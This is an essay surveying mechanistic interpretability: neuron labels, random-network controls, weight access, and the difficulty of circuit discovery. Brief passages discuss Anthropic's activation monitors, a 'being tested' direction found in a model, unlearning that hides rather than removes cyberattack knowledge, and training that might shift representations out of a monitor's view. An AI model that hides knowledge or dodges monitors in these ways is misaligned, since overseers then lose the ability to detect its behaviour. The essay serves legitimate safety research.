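A label is of little use unless it helps someone predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token, and first checked how many of the active neurons matter. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The result is impressive, but Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of training.

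Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model, given only a neuron's description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because if a neuron detects mentions of Colorado, for instance, random text will seldom contain one. Distinguishing real activations from near misses would be harder.

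In a more demanding test, the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its activity with activity that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage they considered repairable, though only in passages where the neuron was strongly active. They also used descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to allow. The method works best on strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

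testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises these results but questions how far they go. People wanted to reverse engineer language models largely because the models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation should be tested there. (The minimum requirement is that it should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt.) The critic proposes trying the method on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

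Even perfect labels for neurons would not explain how the whole network behaves, just as knowing that every transistor in the 6502 is a switch does not explain how it runs Donkey Kong. A neuron labelled "Colorado" is more informative than a switch, but a language model that plans an attack on a computer system may use many neurons over thousands of tokens, and an investigator would have to explain how they work together. Shone and Dunlap took a step towards this kind of explanation by studying simple facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was still readable even though it was spread out.

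### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number, so some passed the statistical test by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal signals that matched whether a review was positive or negative. Several signals passed the usual test of statistical significance. Pure noise passes that test about one time in 20, so about ten of every 200 tests on noise would pass. The researchers deliberately left out the standard correction for running many tests,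 which would probably have removed these results.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, and it distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance. A network with random weights scrambles a sentence but still passes on information about its words, and a probe can learn which words are favourable. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network has learned to use it.

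Developers can check for this by running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights. If a probe is right 75 percent of the time on the trained network and 68 percent on the random copy, at most 7 points reflect what the network learned. For probes, such comparisons remove some false discoveries and make many others look much smaller. The researchers also suggest randomising only one block of a network, or using a copy saved partway through training, to find where or when a result appears. Neuroscientists can similarly shuffle the connections in a simulated fly, as Shiu and colleagues did, but they can't raise a living fly with a randomised brain.

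Sparse autoencoders need the same check, because other researchers have found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Some of the structure in such features may come from the text rather than the network. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions, which helps to show whether neurons are special within one trained model. A comparison with a random network would instead show how much training contributed.

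Experiments that change a network's internal activity can also mislead. Some of these methods have produced explanations of random networks, and exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. An investigator who can choose freely among enough possible explanations is likely to find at least one that fits. The Dallas example is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels first and then changed the model's answer to a particular city. But it supports a claim only about that prompt and close variants, not about how the model recalls every capital.

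### Ruling a behaviour out

A single clear finding inside a network can disprove a claim that the model lacks some ability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. They found evidence in the neurons that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Testing only the models' answers might have missed this, because the models did badly on questions about the subject. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

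Showing that an ability is absent is much harder, because an auditor has to account for everything that remains unexplained. Suppose a model has a million neuron poles and auditors understand all but 2 to 4 percent of them. That leaves 20,000 to 40,000 poles unexplained, along with weak activations that the descriptions do not cover and the combined effects of neurons that auditors understand only individually. These may all be harmless, but a guarantee would have to allow for the worst case, as the proofs for small networks did.

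In remarks quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want from interpretability. He added that the field had already achieved useful things without such guarantees.

Anthropic's monitors have a more modest purpose, which is to catch misbehaviour as it happens by inspecting a model's internal activity. This does not require anyone to have ruled out misbehaviour beforehand. The company already runs them on models in use, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

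## What the cases share and what weight access changes

A language model's owners can read and alter every part of it, but they cannot rule out a behaviour. People studying other systems often had much less access, and some still understood those systems better. The table compares what they had to work with.

| System | All parts readable? | Complete description? | Exact copies and reruns? | Any part editable? | Library of known functions? | How far understanding got |
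|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 microprocessor | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Yes: gates, adders, registers | Complete for engineers; neuroscience's methods recovered fragments |
| Thompson's evolved circuit | Yes, all 1,800 bits | No: the physics of the chip is missing | Only on the same patch of silicon | Yes | Partly: logic gates, used in unusual ways | Much of the logic, but not how the circuit measures a pulse |
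| Minimal cell | Yes, the whole genome | No: a living cell has to read it | No: the chemistry of each cell varies | Yes, if the cell survives | Partly: databases of known proteins | Function unclear for about 15 percent of protein-coding genes |
| Human genome (height) | Yes | No: development and environment matter too | No | Not in people | Partly: a codon table, but none for control sequences | Common variants predict about 40 percent of the variation in people of European ancestry |
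| Sea urchin gene network | In part | No: some inputs seem to be missing | Only the computer model | A few genes at a time | Partly: recurring motifs | Right pattern in 130 of 132 cases |
| Worm nervous system | Wiring only | No: signals outside synapses are missing | No | One neuron at a time | Partly: some cells with known roles | Wiring predicts signals poorly |
| Fruit fly brain | Wiring only | No | Only the simulation | One cell type at a time | Partly: known sensory and motor neurons | 91 percent of 164 predictions right |
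| Modular addition network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: trigonometry | One formula explains 95 percent of the variation in scores; details disputed |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes | Very little | Useful graphs for about a quarter of prompts; labels for most neurons in some models |

The microprocessor, the addition network and the language model have nearly the same entries in the first four columns, but people understand them to very different degrees. So full access is not enough for understanding. It isn't strictly necessary either, since biologists explained much of the sea urchin's early development by altering a few genes at a time in embryos they could never rerun. The column about known functions best matches the results. Engineers already knew what an adder looks like, and Nanda and colleagues already knew the trigonometry that the addition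 network uses.

Nine systems that researchers picked for their own reasons can't prove this. A language model is also much larger than the other two systems that researchers can fully access, and size alone might explain the difference. A library is partly a result of understanding, because biologists could list network motifs only after they had worked out some networks.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers who study brains and those who study artificial networks share the problem of explaining how large numbers of small parts together produce complex behaviour, and that more data does not solve it. The paper cites the worm's wiring diagram as an example. It also lists finding a suitable unit of analysis among the difficulties with large AI systems, and a library of functions is of little use until researchers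 have decided what counts as a part.

### Olah's six advantages over neuroscience

Olah listed the benefits of access in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He said he knew little about neuroscience but was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. He thought researchers should exploit these advantages ruthlessly.

Researchers can record how every neuron in a trained network responds to as many inputs as they like, often millions. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons do not tire, and researchers can return to the same neurons to run a test they forgot. The DREAM5 contestants failed on the digestion of rhamnose because nobody had recorded the right conditions, but researchers studying a trained network can go back and record whatever is missing. This advantage still holds for models that use tools, although such a model may take thousands of steps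 and its behaviour also depends on what the tools return. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on which details of the situation drove a model's decision. If investigators have saved the whole record, they can replay it with one detail changed.

Researchers also have a neural network's weights, which a connectome lacks. Olah thought that a patient researcher could read algorithms off the weights, and Nanda and colleagues later did so for modular addition. The same is true of today's language models, but their attention patterns depend on the text, so researchers must also study the network's activity to find how it reaches a particular answer.

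*Shared weights* reduce the number of distinct neurons. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images when Olah began this research, applies the same small detector at every position in an image. On a grid of 112 by 112 positions, 12,544 neurons share one set of weights, so a researcher who understands one of them understands them all. Olah puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for people to study each. Transformers also share weights, because each layer applies the same MLP to every token, so a longer text adds no distinct neurons. But different layers usually have different weights, and a large language model has far too many distinct neurons for anyone to examine by hand, which is why Tigges and colleagues used AI agents.

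Olah considered it one of the thorniest problems to tell what a neuron detects from what merely tends to accompany it. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear or a patch of fur. To find out, researchers start with random noise as the picture *x* and repeatedly adjust it to raise the neuron's activity *a*:

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*

Adjusting an image to make a neuron more active resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron detects heads, and if only an eye emerges, it probably detects eyes. Features appear in the picture because they made the neuron more active, so a chance correlation like the one between transistors and pixel brightness in the 6502 would not show up. Researchers' choices also affect the picture, because they usually add constraints to keep it from turning into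 meaningless texture. Neuroscientists have tried a similar method using an artificial network as a model of the brain, but part of the resulting picture may excite only the model and not the brain.

This advantage has weakened. Text consists of separate tokens, with no word a tenth of the way from "dog" to "cat", so researchers cannot adjust a sentence in tiny steps. Tigges and colleagues achieved something similar by using descriptions of neurons to write text that activated those neurons unusually strongly. However, a fluent passage contains many words that are not needed to activate the neuron, and researchers have to remove or replace words to find out which ones matter.

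Interventions are also easy. Neuroscientists can silence or activate neurons with light, but a network's owners can silence or activate any neuron and also edit individual connections. Olah cites Bau and colleagues, who removed trees and windows from generated images by silencing neurons, and Hilton and colleagues, who stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Cammarata and colleagues wrote a large piece of a vision network by hand and spliced it into the original. These interventions are also possible in language models, though self-repair can hide how important a removed part was.

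Researchers who silence part of a network must also decide what to replace its activity with. Critics cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) point out that setting the activity to zero may produce a state that never occurred in training. Later layers may then fail because of the strange input rather than the missing information. Using the part's average activity, or its activity on another input, partly avoids this problem but can lead to a different conclusion about which parts matter.

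Finally, everybody can study the same network. Two laboratory mice have different neurons, and a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it. In InceptionV1, Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars. When a colleague at another institution posted pictures made with the network, Olah could recognise by sight which neurons the colleague had used. Researchers can also return to the same network to correct old mistakes. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1 years later and disputed conclusions he had helped to reach.

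For current models, this holds only if the developer publishes the weights. testingthewaters regrets that outsiders cannot know whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to labs' models, whose architectures are secret. Models also go out of date quickly, and a label for neuron 447 in one network does not carry over to its successor. InceptionV1 stayed useful for so long because researchers agreed to keep studying it after better networks had appeared.

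Olah counts it as a bonus that his experiments harm no animals and need no approval from an ethics board, although he thinks it is worth asking whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral consideration.

### What access has been worth so far

Hardly anyone disputes that this access exists, but people disagree about what follows from it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that AI systems, unlike brains, are "white boxes" and are therefore much easier to control. They wrote that someone with the same access to a person's brain could calculate exactly which changes to the synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour.

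Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that everyone should stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts instead. The first is that anyone with the weights can view all of them and adjust them by gradient descent, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. The second is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana". If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably explain why much sooner, and programmers can often explain odd behaviour in Linux within minutes.

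The estimate of decades now looks too pessimistic for simple prompts, since attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers some insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But Byrnes is right to separate the two facts. The formula for adjusting a weight requires only its effect on the loss, so developers can change a network's behaviour without knowing what any weight does. Access therefore helps much more directly with changing a network than with explaining it or predicting what a change will do on untested inputs.

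Byrnes also warns that some of the advantages may not last. A brain changes as it thinks, and if future AI systems also learn continuously, each experiment will slightly change the system. This would be a smaller problem than it is for psychologists, because researchers could save a copy beforehand and reload it. But a description of the saved copy would gradually stop applying to the system in use as that system kept learning.

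### Whether matrices are to blame

Networks store their weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Yudkowsky and others often call these "giant inscrutable matrices", and many critics would prefer to build AI out of something easier to read. In a 2023 debate on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that the matrices are not what makes networks hard to understand.

He argued that general intelligence may require a great many similar connected units. Every intelligent animal has a brain made of them, and programs built on other principles did worse than neural networks despite decades of effort. He granted that this is not proof. But if intelligence does need such units, he thought, matrices are the easiest known form to study. Spiking neurons that each fire at their own moment would be harder to follow, and in an analogue device with physical synapses, just reading the strength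 of a connection might be a major undertaking.

Thompson's experiments support this part of the argument. A digital simulation reproduced his later circuit, which used a clock, but not the original one, which had none. One commenter objected that researchers might safely ignore the timing of neurons, and that nobody has much experience interpreting networks without a common clock. This is possible, but Thompson and Layzell could not ignore timing in the circuit they studied most closely.

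The contributor's boldest claim was that most of the difficulty of interpreting a network comes from what it learns. He argued that because people write about nearly everything, real or imagined, any program that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must contain an elaborate account of the world. He expected that account to be hard to interpret whatever its form. He compared critics of the matrices to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on understanding the planets because the tables of their positions look hopeless, shortly before Kepler used those tables to find his laws.

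A commenter replied by imagining a chatbot that skilled programmers had written by hand. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and an enormous list of facts. Nobody could read all of it, but anyone could find the line about penguins living in Antarctica and change it to Canada, and penguins would then turn up in poems about Canada. A large subject makes a program long but not necessarily tangled. Nobody has built such a program, which was the contributor's original point. An interpretability researcher agreed that there is probably no easy alternative, but thought the contributor underrated how confusing the networks' own structure is.

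Experiments since then suggest that structure matters a lot. The two skull networks drew the same picture, and Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models learned from the same code, but one of each pair was much easier to understand. Cammarata found InceptionV1 far more legible after changes to its design alone. All of these networks consist of matrices, so matrices need not be inscrutable. The subject matter cannot be the only source of difficulty either, since the networks in each pair shared it.

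### Brains as the easier case

Another commenter, who had spent years studying the brain, accepted that biological neurons are harder to work with but thought brains were easier to understand as whole systems. One reason was modularity. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, does a specific job in nearly the same place in every person and even in other species. The other reason was that brains cannot rewire themselves much. He compared a neuron to a house in San Diego whose axon, its long output fibre, ends in Manhattan. Experience may shift the end of the axon to a building a few doors away, but never to Washington. A person with electrodes in the brain therefore could not hide fear by learning to feel it in a different part of the brain. In an artificial network, a function may be located anywhere, in several copies or in fragments, and its location may change after retraining.

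Others replied that a neural network's connections are also fixed, and that changing their strengths alone can produce very different behaviour, so a brain might be just as flexible. They added that more intelligent animals tend to have more cortex, which they considered the least specialised part of the brain. The neuroscientist disagreed, arguing that people greatly overestimate how freely the cortex can reorganise itself.

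The objection matters most when someone applies an explanation to more than one system. Shiu and colleagues could predict the behaviour of living flies from the wiring of a different fly because flies share their cell types. Labels for one language model do not carry over to another in this way. The objection matters little for a single saved network, since its functions stay where they are until somebody trains it again. It becomes serious if developers train a model while monitoring it, because training might move a representation that the monitor detects to a part of the network that the monitor does not cover.

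Pope made a more hopeful argument from the brain in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). He imagines an alien handing over a collection of AIs, some as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person. The alien made no effort to make them understandable. Each one is unique, and nobody can copy or pause it. Investigators have a few decades, 1960s technology, and at most ten electrodes per AI, each much larger than the circuits it touches. Few people would expect them to find the places that carry an AI's reward signal, let alone in much the same position in every AI.

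Yet neuroscientists did this with brains. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats experience a current in certain brain regions as rewarding, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people ten years later. Pope also mentions treatments for depression that stimulate selected neurons, and an experiment that reversibly switched off learned fear in mice. He concludes that evolution produced capable brains that are surprisingly easy to interpret, even though it didn't select for interpretability, so people who aim for interpretable AI should do better.

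This reverses the second premise of the argument from biology and usefully corrects the claim that brains are hopeless to interpret. But finding a place where an electric current changes behaviour is much easier than explaining how the behaviour arises, and Pope counts both as interpretability. By that generous standard, researchers have also made good progress in interpreting language models since he wrote. For example, they found a direction for "being tested" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a single pair of prompts. Pope also suspects that publication bias and overselling make the results about brains look better than they are.

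Pope's suggestions about the cause are more lasting. Like Clune and colleagues, he points to the resources that connections use, which should keep related computations in a brain together. Some training methods have the opposite effect, such as dropout, which turns off a random share of the neurons at each training step. If that share is 10 percent and a single neuron represents trees, the network loses the concept one time in ten. With three such neurons, it loses the concept only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so training favors spreading each concept out. Pope thought developers could get the same benefits in other ways and train directly for ease of interpretation, although a network might then learn to satisfy the measure without becoming any clearer.

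### Concepts and short explanations

Researchers with full access still have to work out what to look for. He et al. give deception as an example. Before searching for the circuits behind it, researchers need to define what lying means for an AI system, and know when the system lies and what its lies achieve. He et al. think that interpretability research has mostly studied physical implementation and neglected such questions.

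Automated searches have the same limitation. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the methods fast enough for large language models generally require a researcher to specify the algorithm first, so they cannot discover one that nobody has thought of. They may also find different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how the researcher sets up the analysis. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier research in which one popular method returned markedly different circuits when the prompts that defined the behaviour were only paraphrased. Neuroscience has had similar trouble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that research groups given the same brain scans and the same question reached different results.

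In some cases, a short explanation may not exist. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so nearly all of the rules need a longer description, whatever language it is written in.

Unlike a random rule, a trained network that answers new questions correctly must have found some regularities, and these allow a shorter description. But language models also store many facts that can't be derived from anything else, such as the capitals of countries, and a complete explanation of that knowledge could hardly be shorter than a list of the facts. Researchers can still explain briefly how a model looks up a capital. Similarly, the 12,111 variants associated with height may have no simple summary, even if the growth of bones does.

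### Searching through combinations of parts

Access to the weights makes a single experiment easy to run, but a network of *N* neurons still has 2ᴺ combinations of neurons to test. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a clever method could avoid testing them all. They studied only multilayer perceptrons, without attention.

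A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons *C* that, with all other neurons silenced, gives the same output as the whole network *M*. For one input *x*, this means *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*). Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a circuit with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but most computer scientists think no fast method can always find one. Such a method would also quickly solve hundreds of other problems for which researchers have found no fast method in decades of trying.

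Finding a circuit that matches the network on *every* input is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. This may help explain why some circuits pass all the tests on one set of examples and fail on others. The problem remains hard even for networks with few layers. It is also intractable to find a circuit guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. For a single input, finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer is likewise NP-complete.

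Easier questions can be answered quickly. Suppose researchers put the neurons in any order and remove the first *k* of them. The network works when *k* = 0 and fails when every neuron is gone, so at some point removing one more neuron must make it fail. Researchers can find such a point by testing the middle of the range, keeping the half that starts with a working network and ends with a failing one, and repeating. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. It yields a working circuit and one neuron that the circuit needs, though many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think existing methods, such as removing components one at a time when doing so changes little, produce useful results partly because they solve a problem like this one instead of the hard one.

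Hadad and colleagues illustrate how removing one part at a time can mislead. Their example has two binary inputs, *p* and *q*, and six parts whose outputs are combined with ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The whole system outputs *q*. Three of its parts compute

*q*, *p* and *p*

The part computing *q* and the two copies of *p* form a working circuit, because *q* ⊕ *p* ⊕ *p* = *q*. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing both copies of *p* leaves *q*, which is the right answer. Another part computes *p* ⊕ *q*, and combining it with one copy of *p* also gives *q*. This second correct circuit does not use the part computing *q*.

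Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification software to prove that a circuit matches the full model over a chosen continuous range of inputs, though the proof doesn't cover inputs outside that range. When they tested this on standard vision models, circuits found by ordinary methods could stop matching the full model after tiny changes to an image.

Neuroscientists face the same combinatorial explosion and can run far fewer experiments. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagines an animal whose complete connectome is known and whose neurons a researcher can silence or stimulate in any combination. He asks how many experiments it would take to answer questions such as which is the smallest set of neurons that can still produce a behaviour. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, every method will sometimes need a number of experiments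 that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The worm's 302 neurons have 2³⁰² possible subsets, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Ramaswamy points out that most of the animals he considered have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for roughly 2.5 billion seconds, so at one experiment per second, a lifetime is too short to test each neuron even once. Weight access removes this limit, because researchers can run as many copies of a network as their computers can handle, and the copies don't wear out. This is a large gain for simple experiments on single neurons, which become feasible. It barely helps with exhaustive searches over subsets of neurons, because a computer a million times faster can search the subsets of a group only about 20 neurons larger in the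 same time.

Both sets of proofs concern the worst case. They show that some networks defeat every fast method, but they don't show that the networks people train are among them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, though they think the evidence so far is against it. Ramaswamy worries that, because the circuits in his proof look rather simple, more complicated ones may well be no easier. But the researchers who explained modular addition and the fly's feeding circuit used what they knew about the task to guess a structure and then tested the guess, rather than looking for the smallest possible set of neurons. Like Gurushankar and Grover's proof, the worst-case proofs apply to networks of any origin.

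Researchers also have practical ways around the worst case. Programs for solving logical puzzles can often handle large NP-complete problems that arise in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that researchers can translate some circuit questions into problems of this kind. Researchers can also narrow the search beforehand. Checking whether any combination of 20 suspected backup neurons affects an answer takes at most about a million tests. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used twelve behaviours to train a program to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The program then recovered the known circuits for behaviours not used in training without a new search, although searching separately for each behaviour still gave better results in size and cost.
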